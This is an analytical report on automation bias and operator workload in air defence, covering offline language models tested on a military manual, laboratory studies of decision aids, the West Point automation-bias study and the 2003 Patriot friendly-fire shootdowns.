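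Dantas, Cunha and Dietzsch (2026) tested language models that run offline, for places where secrecy rules out online services. The models search a military manual and answer questions about it. They gave a ten-question multiple-choice test on the basics of radio waves and antennas to three models and to four image analysts of the Brazilian Air Force, who had the manual open.

Three analysts got all ten questions right and the fourth got eight, for an average of 9.5. The best-balanced model, Qwen 2.5 with 14 billion parameters, also got eight. The claim in the paper's summary that it "matches the human score" is true only of the lowest human score.

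The model took 7.1 minutes to give only the letter of each answer, while the analysts took 15 to 42 minutes and averaged 26.5. When it also had to justify its answers in a few lines, it took 20.3 minutes, longer than the fastest analyst. An officer who wants to check an answer needs the justification, so the longer time is more relevant. Much of the delay came from the hardware, because the model was too big for the laptop's graphics memory. A smaller model that did fit answered all ten questions in half a minute but got only seven right, and only five when it had to give reasons.

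The analysts also wrote a report on a target in a reconnaissance image without AI, then filled in the NASA-TLX on a scale of 1 to 7. They found the work demanding, rating mental demand at 6.0 and effort at 5.0 on average, with an overall score of 4.2. Dantas and colleagues argue that their system could directly reduce this mental effort. This is plausible, since searching a long manual is tedious, but the study did not test it, because no analyst wrote a report with the model's help and the models took a different test. The researchers plan to have the same analysts write a report with the system and rate their workload again, which would be a proper comparison. With only four analysts, though, one person's unusual ratings could change the result.

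Identifying a radar in a photograph is also much slower than air defence. A crew with 15 seconds to reject an engagement cannot question a model that takes two minutes to give a justified answer.

### Laboratory studies of air defence tasks

Laboratory experiments are smaller and less realistic, but researchers can control what the software does. Several experiments have tested the simplest kind of help, making unimportant tracks less noticeable.

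In *Heuristic Automation for Decluttering Tactical Displays* (2005), St. John, Smallman and colleagues had 27 experienced U.S. Navy personnel monitor a crowded sky in a simulated naval air defence task. The software estimated how threatening each aircraft was and dimmed the symbols of the less threatening ones. Participants responded to threats 25% faster than with an ordinary display, and 25 of the 27 preferred the new one. They did not trust the software blindly, but spot-checked the dimmed aircraft. The dimming made very little difference to which aircraft they considered dangerous. This is encouraging, because the dimmed aircraft stayed on the display and participants could correct the software if it was wrong.

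Hallenberg and Palmgren (2025), in *Visualizing AI-Supported Adaptivity in Command and Control Interfaces*, tested a similar idea with the Swedish defence company Saab. Their filter changes what a radar operator's display shows. They carried out the AI's functions by hand rather than building it. When workload was high, operators performed better with the filter, had better situation awareness and felt more in control. When workload was low, performance and awareness were about the same with and without the filter, but operators felt more in control without it.

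An operator with few tracks gains little when software filters some of them out, and may wonder what it has hidden. The result fits the idea of adaptive automation, in which software takes on more work when the operator is busy. But a real AI would sometimes filter out the wrong track, and a test in which people do the AI's job by hand shows little about that danger.

Automated advice on what to do can increase workload. Wright and Kaber, in *Effects of Automation of Information-Processing Functions on Teamwork* (2005), gave 40 two-person teams a simulated task of defending a region. Automating the analysis of information improved the teams' coordination ratings. Automating the choice of action made teams more effective when the task was easy, but also increased their workload. One likely reason is that the teams had to understand the situation themselves and also judge the computer's suggestion.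 If so, a weapon recommendation reduces a crew's workload only once the crew stops working out its own answer, and the crew then can't easily tell when the recommendation is wrong.

### Taking over when the automation fails

Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist who studied people running industrial plants, described this problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). Designers leave the operator with the tasks they could not work out how to automate. The operator also has to watch the machine and take over if it fails. But people are bad at watching for rare events, and they get worse at a job they seldom do by hand. A failure is likely to require more skill than normal operation, and it comes when the operator is out of practice. Bainbridge therefore thought that the most reliable automatic systems might need the most operator training.

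Monitoring is also tiring. Warm, Parasuraman and Matthews reviewed the research in *Vigilance Requires Hard Mental Work and Is Stressful* (2008) and found that people give high workload ratings to monitoring tasks even when they hardly do anything. A count of button presses or radio calls would not measure this workload. Integration can reduce the number of actions a Patriot crew takes per hour and still leave the crew exhausted by the end of a long shift.

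Bainbridge also noted that an operator needs time to understand the situation before taking over. In plants run by hand, operators came to the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. An air defence crew that has lost track of the battle may not have time to catch up before a missile arrives.

*Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation* (2014), a meta-analysis of 18 experiments by Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues, examined how common these effects are. It compared lower with higher degrees of automation, where a higher degree means that the machine does more of each task or takes over later stages, such as deciding. Routine performance clearly improved with more automation. Workload also fell while the automation worked properly, though this pattern was weaker. But when the automation failed, people with more of it did worse and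 had lower situation awareness.

The harm was most likely when automation went from analysing information to choosing an action. In air defence, that is roughly the step from ranking threats to recommending which battery should fire. An officer who gets only a ranked list still has to think about what each battery can do, which is useful practice for when the software fails. A recommendation lets the officer skip that thinking. IBCS and most other systems now on sale make such recommendations, so they carry the greater risk.

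Many researchers call this trade-off the lumberjack effect, because a taller tree falls harder. In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) disputed that the effect applies to real work. They studied professional operators in a nuclear power plant simulator and did not find it. Experts in a complex control room may have ways of staying informed that volunteers in a simple laboratory task lack.

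Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues replied in the same year that the study had not properly tested the effect, because it did not measure routine performance, assessed situation awareness in an unsuitable way and may have had too few participants to detect a difference. They added that the operators' own ratings supported the trade-off. These objections are serious, and a small study that finds no effect doesn't show that there is none. But Jamieson and Skraaning have a point about air defence too, since its crews are trained and work as a team. The direction of the effect seems fairly well supported, though its size in a real control post is unknown.

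Losing the network is probably the hardest failure for an air defence crew whose systems are joined. The crew stops receiving tracks from other radars, and the software can no longer recommend distant launchers. The crew goes back to voice reports and its own radar, which leaves it with more work and less information than before.

### Do armed forces use the savings to cut crews?

If software saves work, an armed force can lighten its crews' workload, let them handle more targets, or employ fewer people. It is hard to tell from public documents which option air forces and armies have chosen. A basic IBCS control post has two operators, compared with three for Patriot, but that does not show how many soldiers will be on shift in a war.

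The U.S. Government Accountability Office's *Navy Force Structure* (2017) describes how the U.S. Navy reduced ship crews from 2003 to 2012 to save money and later reversed some of the cuts. The office found that the Navy's method of calculating how many sailors a ship needs left out part of their work. In 2017, two accidents killed 17 sailors, and the Navy's Fleet Forces Command named poor design of the way sailors and equipment worked together as a key factor. DOT&E cited these accidents when it warned that systems that increase operators' workload could reduce a mission's effectiveness. Ships need many people for maintenance, so this experience applies only partly to a control post, but it shows that a force can cut a crew before counting all the work the crew does.

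The queue formula shows why a smaller crew can look like a success at first. Suppose two operators each receive 1.5 tracks a minute and need 25 seconds per decision. They are busy 63% of the time and clear a track in about 67 seconds on average. New software cuts each decision to 15 seconds, and the force removes one operator. The remaining operator handles all three tracks a minute, is busy 75% of the time and clears a track in 60 seconds on average. The smaller crew is slightly faster, so it would score better in a test without failures.

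If the software then fails, each decision takes 25 seconds again. One operator can make only 2.4 decisions a minute while three tracks arrive each minute, so six more tracks will be waiting after ten minutes. The original two operators would have carried on as before. This estimate is optimistic because it assumes that the remaining operator can still make a decision by hand in 25 seconds after relying on the software for months.

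## Why do people follow wrong advice from a machine, or reject right advice?

Automation bias leads to errors of commission and omission. An operator makes the first kind by approving a shot at a friendly aircraft because the software has labelled it hostile, and the second by missing a cruise missile because the software has filtered it out as a bird. A wrong recommendation gives the crew something to check, but nothing prompts them to look again when the software gives no alert. Reducing automation bias can also worsen algorithm aversion, because an officer can avoid every error of commission by rejecting all recommendations, including correct ones.

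### A simulated flight with an imperfect aid

Much of this research goes back to an experiment that Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) describe in *Does automation bias decision-making?* Skitka's *Automation*, a report to NASA, gives fuller figures for what appears to be the same experiment. Eighty students each flew eight simulated flights of just over eight minutes. They used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target, and pressed a button whenever the aircraft passed a point on a map or a gauge entered its red zone. Half had a computer aid that announced these events and told them what to do. The researchers told these students that the aid could be wrong but the map and the gauges were always right.

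Of the 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction on another six. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events (41%), while students without it missed 0.18 of the same six (3%). Those with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions (65%), although a glance at the map or the gauges would have shown the mistake. Only one student followed none of them, and almost a quarter followed all six.

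Over all 100 events in the 1999 paper, students with the aid gave more correct responses than those without it, 88.7 compared with 83.7, although according to the abstract people without the aid did better. Students with the aid gave about eleven more correct responses on the 88 events that it handled properly, and about six fewer on the other twelve. The aid was useful if all mistakes matter equally. If a mistake on those twelve events did twice as much damage as any other, the aid would have done more harm than good. An air defence commander must likewise weigh the attackers that a crew hits thanks to the software against the friendly aircraft that the crew hits because of it.

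Students with and without the aid rated the task as equally difficult, and those with the aid were no better at tracking the target.

### Why people stop checking

Limited attention is the simplest explanation. The joystick task never stopped, so a student who expected the aid to signal a gauge problem could watch the target instead. Alerts are meant to allow this, and it works well unless the aid misses a problem.

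People can also act on a machine's advice instead of checking it. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) describes a simulator trial in which pilots received a false warning of an engine fire. The researchers had reminded them beforehand that they could check five other signs of fire, but almost all the pilots shut down the engine. In a questionnaire afterwards, the same pilots said that the warning alone was not enough to diagnose a fire and that it would be safer to leave the engine running.

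Some pilots may sincerely believe that they checked. Mosier, Skitka and Heers report in the *International Journal of Aviation Psychology* that pilots who explained their decisions were likely to "remember" cues that they expected but that had not been there. An honest air defence officer may likewise remember confirming evidence that never appeared on the display, so investigators of a mistaken shootdown should compare the crew's account with the recorded data.

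Reliable software makes the problem worse. An operator who checks advice that is right 99 times in 100 will rarely find an error, and will probably check less. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made significantly more errors of this kind with constantly accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varied. But excessive trust is only part of the explanation, because a person can doubt a machine in general and still not check it on a particular occasion. Skitka's students thought that about 82% of the aid's instructions were right, when the true figure was 94%, and they still followed most of the wrong ones.

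People also feel less responsible when they share a task. Psychologists use the term social loafing for people making less effort in a group than they would alone, and Aviation Today reports that the researchers think people may treat a computer as another member of the group. Skitka found that students who felt the aid had relieved them of responsibility followed more wrong instructions (correlation 0.66) and missed more events (0.44). However, the students reported this feeling after the flights, so some may have been explaining mistakes they had already noticed.

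In another experiment, Skitka tested whether a colleague would help by comparing 48 students working alone with 48 pairs. The co-pilot in each pair also had to watch for events while doing arithmetic. The pairs made about as many errors of both kinds as those working alone. An air defence officer and assistant who look at the same recommendation may therefore not provide two real checks.

People's own sense of responsibility seems to matter more than accountability imposed by others. Mosier and colleagues imposed accountability on some pilots and found no significant effect on their performance. But pilots who said they felt accountable for how they worked with the automation checked it more often and made fewer errors. A sense of responsibility may make pilots careful, or careful pilots may just be more likely to report one.

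Under time pressure, each check adds more delay. In the earlier queue example, an operator receiving three tracks a minute and spending 15 seconds on each cleared a track in 60 seconds on average, including the wait. If the operator spends four more seconds checking each recommendation, the average rises to 380 seconds, because the operator is now busy 95% of the time. During a heavy attack, skipping the check may be the only way to keep up, though it may look careless afterwards. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, caution that time limits, workload and stress can increase or reduce automation bias, depending on the task.

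### Why people reject right advice

An operator who has already reached an answer needs a reason to change it. If the software gives only a label, the operator has to choose between the two answers without knowing why they differ. Operators also remember the machine's mistakes, and *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) cites earlier research in which people distrusted a normally reliable system after it had failed.

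False alarms also lead crews to distrust a system. In the earlier example with few hostile tracks, two out of three hostile labels were wrong. A crew that learned to ignore these labels would be right most of the time, but it would also ignore the real attackers. Some distrust is therefore a sensible response to experience and becomes harmful only when the situation changes. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin also cite the USS *Vincennes*, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, as a case in which the crew rejected correct output from its system, though this reading is disputed.

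Horowitz and Kahn tested both faults with 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Respondents used the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail to judge whether it belonged to their own military or an enemy's. After five practice rounds with feedback, they did ten rounds in which they had 10 or 7 seconds to answer and could not see all of the aircraft clearly. An AI algorithm or a human analyst then usually gave an identification, and respondents could keep or change their first answer. The researchers varied at random whether this advice was right, and also varied whether they described the adviser as extensively tested or still undergoing testing.

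Respondents changed their answer after 23% of the recommendations. They were most willing to listen to a well-tested human analyst, but if the adviser was still being tested, they preferred the AI to the human. People who had done well in practice were harder to persuade. Those with a perfect practice score changed their answer after 18% of the AI's recommendations, compared with over 25% for those who got every practice round wrong.

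The best-known result relates people's prior knowledge of AI to how often they changed their answers after its recommendations. Horowitz and Kahn combined knowledge, familiarity and experience into one index. Their statistical model estimates that people with the lowest score changed their answer after 20% of the AI's recommendations, compared with 25% for a middling score and 16% for the highest. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this as a version of the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate their understanding of it. In their view, beginners are wary, people with a little knowledge rely on AI too much, and experts strike a balance.

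The evidence for the last step is weaker than the curve suggests. The model's coefficients put the peak at an index of about 0.42, but three-quarters of respondents scored below about 0.31, so only a minority of respondents provide evidence for the decline. More importantly, these rates count every change of answer, whether the advice was right or wrong, so an expert who changes an answer only 16% of the time may be well calibrated or simply stubborn. A separate analysis of people who had done poorly in practice provides better evidence. Among their changes between right and wrong answers, the share that went from wrong to right rose from about 50% to nearly 70% as knowledge of AI increased, which suggests that knowledge helped these people tell good advice from bad.

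### The West Point study

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin repeated the experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at the United States Military Academy at West Point. They had emailed 529 cadets on a compulsory course and offered a few bonus points for taking part. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were no older than 25 and had attended university. They describe the results as the first direct experimental evidence on automation bias in a military population.

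The main analysis covers the easier rounds with AI advice, because respondents in those rounds could see enough of the aircraft to check the advice. Cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 20 of 516 trials (3.9%), and the public did so in 143 of 1,592 (9.0%). The study's adjusted rates were 8.3% for the cadets (95% confidence interval 4.4% to 12.1%) and 18.2% for the public (15.0% to 21.3%).

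The two sets of rates differ mainly because they are percentages of different totals. The lower rates are shares of all trials with AI advice, including those in which the advice was right and this mistake was impossible. The adjusted rates cover only the 870 trials in which the advice was wrong, and also account for age, sex, practice score, trust in AI and knowledge of AI. About half of all the advice was wrong, so counting only those trials roughly doubles the rate. For a commander, the adjusted rates are the better guide to how often an operator will accept a wrong recommendation.

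Even these figures probably understate the danger. The 870 trials appear to include some in which the respondent had already chosen the wrong answer, which the advice only confirmed. If respondents were right as often as in the practice rounds, cadets who first chose the right answer gave it up about 11% of the time, and members of the public about 35%. These estimates are rough because the real rounds were harder than the practice ones, but they suggest the gap between the groups is real and may be larger than reported.

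The figures for rejecting right advice are much less reliable. Kahn and colleagues report that cadets rejected it in 44.4% of trials and the public in 45.1%, and conclude that people reject right advice far more often than they follow wrong advice. They say they counted only trials in which the AI contradicted the respondent's first answer, but their totals are too high for that. The 236 cadets did five easier rounds each, and four out of nine rounds had AI advice, which gives about 524 trials with advice. The reported total is 516, so it must include nearly all the trials in which the cadet and the AI agreed.

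The advice would have been right in about 258 of those 516 trials, and the study counts 229 of these as rejections. If all 229 were real rejections, the cadets' first answer would have been wrong in almost nine out of ten of the trials with right advice, although they had got 77% right in practice. The study probably counted cadets who were right from the start, and saw no reason to change their answer, as having rejected the advice. The 45% is therefore not evidence of how common algorithm aversion is, or of whether cadets are as prone to it as the public.

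The cadets also changed their answer almost twice as often when the adviser was described as extensively tested as when it was described as still being tested. Whether the adviser was an AI or a person made no significant difference. The description of testing hardly affected the young members of the public. The cadets' response was reasonable, but it could not improve their accuracy here, because advisers with either description were wrong equally often.

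### Did training make the difference?

Kahn and colleagues suggest that West Point's teaching on AI and military decisions may explain the cadets' results, but say they cannot prove it. Another possible explanation is that the cadets were better at recognising the aircraft. They got 77% of the practice rounds right, while the public got 52%, barely better than chance. Somebody who is guessing has more reason to follow advice than somebody who can see that the wing has the wrong shape. Kahn and colleagues adjusted for practice scores and found that they made no significant difference, but five practice rounds give only a rough measure of skill.

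Knowledge of AI also made no significant difference to how often respondents followed wrong advice once the analysis adjusted for which group they belonged to, although the cadets as a group scored much higher on it. If learning about AI were the main cause, one would expect at least some sign of it in the adjusted analysis.

The groups differed in other ways too. The researchers surveyed the public in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, by which time AI tools had become much more common. The cadets all attended one selective American academy, while the public respondents came from nine countries. The cadets were volunteers taking a 12-minute survey, without a crew, a long shift or lives at stake, so their low error rate may not carry over to a battery's control post.

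The design also could not test errors of omission. Respondents gave only one answer in rounds without advice, so the researchers could not see whether anyone missed something because they had received none. This is a large gap when applying the results to crews that rely on software to filter their displays.

Skitka's laboratory experiment with pairs gives more direct evidence about training, because she varied what the students learned. Those who were taught about both kinds of error and how to avoid them followed an average of 2.59 of six wrong instructions, compared with 3.84 after ordinary training, but they missed just as many unannounced events. The effect of training on soldiers remains largely untested.

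Other recent work on military users has mostly studied attitudes. According to Kahn and colleagues, research by Lushenko and Sparrow (2024) and Lushenko (2025) shows that some military groups trust AI in principle but are conservative about how to use and supervise it. Similarly, the West Point cadets were more likely than the public to find AI exciting, but they were also more worried about its dangers and less inclined to think it more accurate than people. Such caution is welcome, but the pilots who shut down a healthy engine also had the right attitude on the questionnaire, so it does not show what officers will do with a recommendation and ten seconds to decide.

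### When does a person add anything?

A cautious operator can still make the decisions of a good machine worse. Signal detection theory, a standard way of describing decisions from uncertain evidence, helps to show when this happens. It assumes that each observation gives a score, such as how threatening a track looks. Hostile tracks tend to score higher than harmless ones, but the scores of the two groups form bell curves that overlap. The distance between the centres of the curves, measured in standard deviations, is called sensitivity and written d′. At a d′ of zero, the observer cannot tell the two groups apart.

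The observer also needs a threshold above which to call a track hostile. A lower threshold catches more hostile tracks but causes more false alarms. With a threshold midway between the two curves, an observer with a d′ of 1 catches 69% of hostile tracks and wrongly flags 31% of harmless ones. At a d′ of 2.3, the figures are 87% and 13%.

Douer and Meyer (2019), in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, use this theory to calculate how much a person should contribute to a joint decision. They measure the person's share as

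R = H(X|Y) / H(X)

X is the person's decision and Y is the machine's label. H(X) is the entropy of the decision, a measure in bits of how hard it is to predict. It equals −Σ p log₂ p, where p is the probability of each possible choice. H(X|Y) is the uncertainty about the decision that remains once the label is known. R is zero if the person always copies the machine, because no uncertainty remains, and one if the person ignores it.

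Suppose a machine labels half of all tracks hostile, and an officer overrides one in ten labels of each kind. H(X) is 1 bit and H(X|Y) is about 0.47, so the officer's share is 47%. It would also be 47% if the officer chose those overrides at random. The measure shows how much a person influences the decisions, but accuracy is also needed to tell whether that influence helps.

Douer and Meyer tested this with 60 students in a simulated factory. The students judged from the length of a rectangle whether an item was defective, while a red or green light showed how a machine had classified it. The researchers set how hard the rectangles were to tell apart and how accurate the machine was, and compared the students' behaviour with the best possible use of both sources.

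| Student's d′ | Machine's d′ | Best share for the student | Actual share | Best joint d′ | Actual joint d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 69% | 77% | 1.3 | 1.1 |
| 1 | 2.3 | 12% | 46% | 2.3 | 2.0 |
| 2.3 | 1 | 87% | 85% | 2.3 | 2.1 |
| 2.3 | 2.3 | 47% | 60% | 3.0 | 2.6 |

Most groups came fairly close to the best share, but students with poor information and a good machine took almost four times the share they should have. Their joint d′ was 2.0, lower than the machine's 2.3, so they would have done better to follow the light every time. With a midway threshold, a d′ of 2.0 means about 16 mistakes per 100 items, and 2.3 means about 13. These students did recognise that the machine was good, and rated it well above the less accurate one. Douer and Meyer conclude that they overestimated their own ability.

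The last row of the table is the best case for keeping a person involved. A student and a machine of equal ability could together reach a d′ of 3.0, which would cut mistakes from about 13 per 100 to 7, but only if they have partly different evidence. An officer who sees only the track and the label the software derived from it can add little, however conscientious they are. If the officer also has a pilot's voice report or knows of a late change to a flight plan, they can correct the software if there is time to use that information.

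The factory task is much simpler than an air battle. *Operator Responsibility for Outcomes* (2019), which demonstrates the same measure, presents it as only an initial step towards measuring responsibility in real systems. The measure describes a person's average influence over many decisions and does not show who is to blame for any one of them.

A machine's threshold can matter as much as its sensitivity. Douer and Meyer calculated that the good machine, if set to miss almost nothing, would catch 99.6% of defective items but also flag 65% of the good items, and only about half of its red lights would be right. The best share for a student with poor information would then rise from 12% to 73%, although the machine could still tell the items apart as well as before. Likewise, if identification software labelled tracks hostile on slight evidence, the crew would have to do most of the sorting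 themselves, with weaker evidence than the machine's.

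## Why did Patriot batteries shoot down friendly aircraft in 2003?

During the American-led invasion of Iraq in 2003, U.S. Army Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and a U.S. Navy F/A-18 Hornet, killing three airmen. According to the Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the U.S. defense secretary, Patriot's job was to stop ballistic missiles, not aircraft. It could also defend itself against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on a radar's signal. The Tornado was mistaken for an anti-radiation missile and the Hornet for a ballistic missile. Once a track counted as a missile, the usual protections for aircraft, such as leaving identification to a higher commander, no longer prevented the batteries from firing.

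### The Tornado, 23 March

The fullest public account is the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), which summarises the findings of a Royal Air Force board of inquiry. The Tornado was the second of a pair returning from Iraq to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait. Ground crew had tested its encrypted IFF, known as Mode 4, before the engines started, and the navigator checked the switches at the right times in flight. But the board found no firm evidence that the aircraft had answered any IFF query during the mission. The most likely cause was a power failure that might not show up in the cockpit.

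A Patriot crew was watching for ballistic missiles when the Tornado began its descent. The battery's software compared each track with stored criteria for anti-radiation missiles. These criteria were very broad because they covered the many types available worldwide instead of the ones Iraq was known to have. The descending Tornado met the criteria, and a symbol on the crew's display identified it as an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them.

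The crew sent an IFF query and got no reply. They then fired in self-defence, which the rules of engagement allowed them to do on their own authority. The missile hit the Tornado at 2.48 a.m. local time, at 17,938 feet (about 5,470 m), and killed both men aboard instantly.

The crew learned little new from the unanswered IFF query, because the software had already used the lack of a reply as one of its criteria for labelling the aircraft a missile.

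The crew had few other ways to check the aircraft's identity. All coalition aircraft also used Mode 1 codes, which are simpler and unencrypted, but the battery had not loaded them. Its communications equipment was still in transit from the United States, so it could reach its battalion only through a radio relay at a neighbouring battery. The Army calls this "autonomous operation", and the crew lacked the wider air picture.

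The board put the time for the decision at about one minute. John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the U.S. Army Research Laboratory, puts it at less than ten seconds in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (2007), a study of the Army's programme for fitting equipment to its users. Neither the board nor Hawley explains when the time starts. A minute might have been enough to call the neighbouring battery, but in ten seconds the crew could do little except trust the symbol or reject it. The board's figure is probably safer because the board had witness statements from both countries' personnel. The board also concluded that if the crew had held fire, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado because its flight path was changing.

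Officials at U.S. Central Command, which ran the war, attributed the misidentification to the failed transponder and concluded that the crew had followed the rules, according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). The British board agreed that the crew had followed the rules but considered the rules part of the problem, because they weren't robust enough to protect a friendly aircraft that the software had labelled a missile.

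### The F/A-18, 2 April

The first loss led commanders and pilots to see Patriot as dangerous. About two days later, an American F-16 fired on a Patriot radar. NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown* reports that the pilot believed the radar had targeted him, and that his missile damaged the radar but hurt nobody. Fox News' *Patriot missile problems caused friendly fire deaths* reports that a Patriot system had been tracking the fighter by mistake.

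Commanders also told batteries to keep their launchers on standby. Hawley (2017) explains in *Patriot Wars* that this left the software in automatic mode but stopped it from firing until someone returned a launcher to ready status. The commanders apparently wanted a second look at each target before firing.

On 2 April, Lieutenant Nathan White was flying one of two Hornets near Karbala, in central Iraq, returning to the aircraft carrier *Kitty Hawk*. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) gives the order of events, but not the times, from Central Command's summary. One Patriot battery reported an Iraqi missile to its battalion's command post, which designated the track as a missile. Seconds later, a second battery nearer the front also reported a missile, and judged that it was heading for the battery and the troops it was protecting. Each report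 made the soldiers at both batteries and the command post more confident that the missile was real.

The Post says that the command post then ordered the launch of two missiles. According to Hawley, the batteries fired because of a misunderstanding. The tactical director at the command post ordered "Bring your launchers to ready", meaning only to prepare, but the batteries were in automatic mode against ballistic missiles, so the first available launcher fired. The director either didn't know which mode they were in or forgot it under pressure. Central Command's summary, quoted by NBC News, says that the command post ordered the battery "to launch status" and that soldiers broke the proper procedures for doing so, which fits Hawley's version fairly well.

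White radioed that he could see two missiles launching. He tried to evade them, but they destroyed his aircraft in less than ten seconds, according to his father, who got the account from Navy officials.

What the radars had detected is less clear. According to Central Command's summary and Hawley's 2007 account, the soldiers mistook the Hornet for a missile. In 2017, however, Hawley wrote that electromagnetic interference had created a false ballistic missile track and the battery had fired at it. The interceptor's seeker, he wrote, failed to find a missile and found the Hornet nearby instead.

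If this is right, a perfect IFF system might not have saved White, because the crew was not trying to identify his aircraft. And if the same interference affected both radars, the second battery's report added almost no evidence, although it made everybody more certain.

An Army board later recommended a reprimand for the tactical director, finding that there had been enough evidence after the launch to stop the missiles. Hawley calls this finding hindsight. Central Command took no disciplinary action.

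### What does "18% of engagements" mean?

The commander of the Army's air defence centre asked the Army Research Laboratory to study the losses because he considered the rate of friendly fire unacceptable. Two of the 11 engagements by American Patriot units, or 18%, had hit friendly aircraft. The Army concluded that the other nine had destroyed Iraqi ballistic missiles, while the Defense Science Board was sure of eight and thought the ninth probable.

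The rate of two in eleven, or 18%, is accurate for that war, but the sample is too small to predict the rate in another war well. Even if the engagements had been independent trials under the same conditions, the exact 95% confidence interval for the true rate would run from about 2% to 52%.

It also combines two kinds of decision. Nine of the ten engagements of supposed ballistic missiles were correct, but the only target engaged as an anti-radiation missile was the Tornado. One case is weak evidence, but it supports the British board's complaint that the criteria were too broad, because most objects that meet broad criteria for a rare threat will be something else.

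The rate does not give the risk to a pilot either. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, so Patriot shot down roughly one in 20,000. There were more than 4,000 friendly flights for every enemy missile, which is the base-rate problem again. With only nine real missiles, keeping wrong engagements below 1% of the total would have required Patriot to shoot down at most one friendly aircraft in about 450,000 sorties.

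### Hawley's diagnosis

Hawley's team spent the summer and autumn of 2004 reading the inquiry documents, interviewing people at Fort Bliss, the home of Army air defence, and watching crews train. In his account, the mistakes began long before the war. Developers left operators the tasks that had not been automated, without working out whether a person could do them. Bainbridge had already described this problem. Patriot's automatic mode, for example, took its engagement logic from Safeguard, a system for intercepting nuclear missiles at the edge of space, where friendly aircraft were not a concern. Patriot worked much lower, among friendly aircraft, but its automatic mode gave operators few chances to influence an engagement.

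The Army had also received warnings from a series of operational tests, in which Patriot sometimes misclassified tracks. Software upgrades did not fully fix the problem, and crews' training and procedures did not cover it. Developers assumed that operators would catch the errors, but nobody tested whether they could.

Patriot's apparent success against Iraqi missiles in 1991 made people trust it more. The Army used less experienced crews and gave them less training. Hawley quotes this description of the resulting culture: "Reacting quickly, engaging early, and trusting the system without question." Crews trained largely through drills, which they passed by carrying out the correct steps, and the Army posted inexperienced people to key positions. The Army's board of inquiry criticised the "rote drills" and wrote that Patriot was "too lethal" for crews with such limited training.

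An Army briefing from July 2003 supports part of this. According to Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), the briefing found that after 12 years of training mainly on ballistic missiles, Patriot officers had lost some of the skills needed to track everything else in the air.

Hawley was not neutral. In 1992 he had warned the Army against relying on automatic mode, in an early version of the paper he later published with Mares and Giammanco, and the losses supported his warning. But the criticism of training does not depend on him, because the Army's board, the British board and the Defense Science Board all made some version of it.

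His causal model has a different weakness, which is that it explains why a crew was likely to accept a wrong label, but not why this happened to two aircraft and not to the thousands of others that flew over the same batteries. This is because the general who commissioned it wanted to know how the Army had got into a position where such accidents were almost inevitable, not to have each one dissected again. The same habits of quick reaction also helped crews to engage nine ballistic missiles in time, none of which caused damage or deaths on the coalition side.

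The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado could have been both inexperienced, as a British press report preserved in the AI Incident Database describes them, and fully trained, as the British board describes them. The board added that their training had focused on recognising generic threats, not on the threats specific to Iraq or on spotting false alarms. The crew could therefore have completed every required course without practising how to recognise a false alarm, which they needed to do that night.

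### Identification and isolation

The British board and the Defense Science Board put more weight on what the crews could not have known. The Defense Science Board's first finding was that Mode 4 IFF had "performed very poorly" throughout the war. Exercises had shown the same weakness for years, and the Defense Science Board wrote that it remained puzzled why nobody had found the resolve to fix it. About 60 Patriot units were watching 41,000 flights, which made millions of observations of friendly aircraft possible, so even a very improbable failure was likely to happen eventually.

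The second finding was that the major air defence systems did not really share a picture of the airspace. Patriot, AWACS radar aircraft and the Navy's Aegis ships lacked the links, matching software and overall design needed to exchange tracks and match them, though commanders tended to assume that this happened. A battery could therefore be "very much alone".

The British board was certain that a Mode 4 reply would have prevented the Tornado from being labelled a missile and shot down. It thought a better air picture would probably have helped the Patriot crew recognise a friendly aircraft with broken IFF. It also criticised the air force's planning. The Tornado had followed the published speeds and heights for returning aircraft, but the planners who set them had not taken account of where the Patriot batteries were and where their missiles could reach. There was a procedure for returning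 without IFF, but an aircrew could use it only if they knew their IFF had failed.

Isolation is a much weaker explanation for the Hornet shootdown. The two batteries and the command post were in contact, which is how they all came to share one battery's mistake. Neither the Post nor Hawley mentions a fault in the Hornet's own IFF. Hawley's diagnosis fits better, because the final error was that a director did not realise what an order would do to batteries in automatic mode. A better trained director might have known, but a display that warned "this order will fire" might also have worked, and would have relied less on the director's memory.

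The two explanations overlap. The Defense Science Board's third finding was that Patriot's largely automatic way of operating suited heavy missile attacks but not a sky full of friendly aircraft, and it recommended giving operators more control. Hawley blames faulty track classification as well as the crews. They disagree mainly about which failure to fix first. For the Tornado, the evidence favours starting with IFF and the missile criteria, since fixing either would probably have saved the aircraft even with the same crew. For the Hornet, it favours starting with training and the design of the controls.

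### Would a better network have saved either aircraft?

Integration would probably have improved the Tornado's chances but would not have made it safe. Its IFF had probably sent no replies during the whole mission, so no other radar could have received one. The network would have needed other evidence that the track was friendly, such as a record of its flight from take-off, its place behind another Tornado or its position on a planned route home. It would then have had to match that track to the one the battery had classified as a missile, and send the result to the battery within a minute. The Defense Science Board doubted that the systems of 2003 could match tracks from different sensors well enough.

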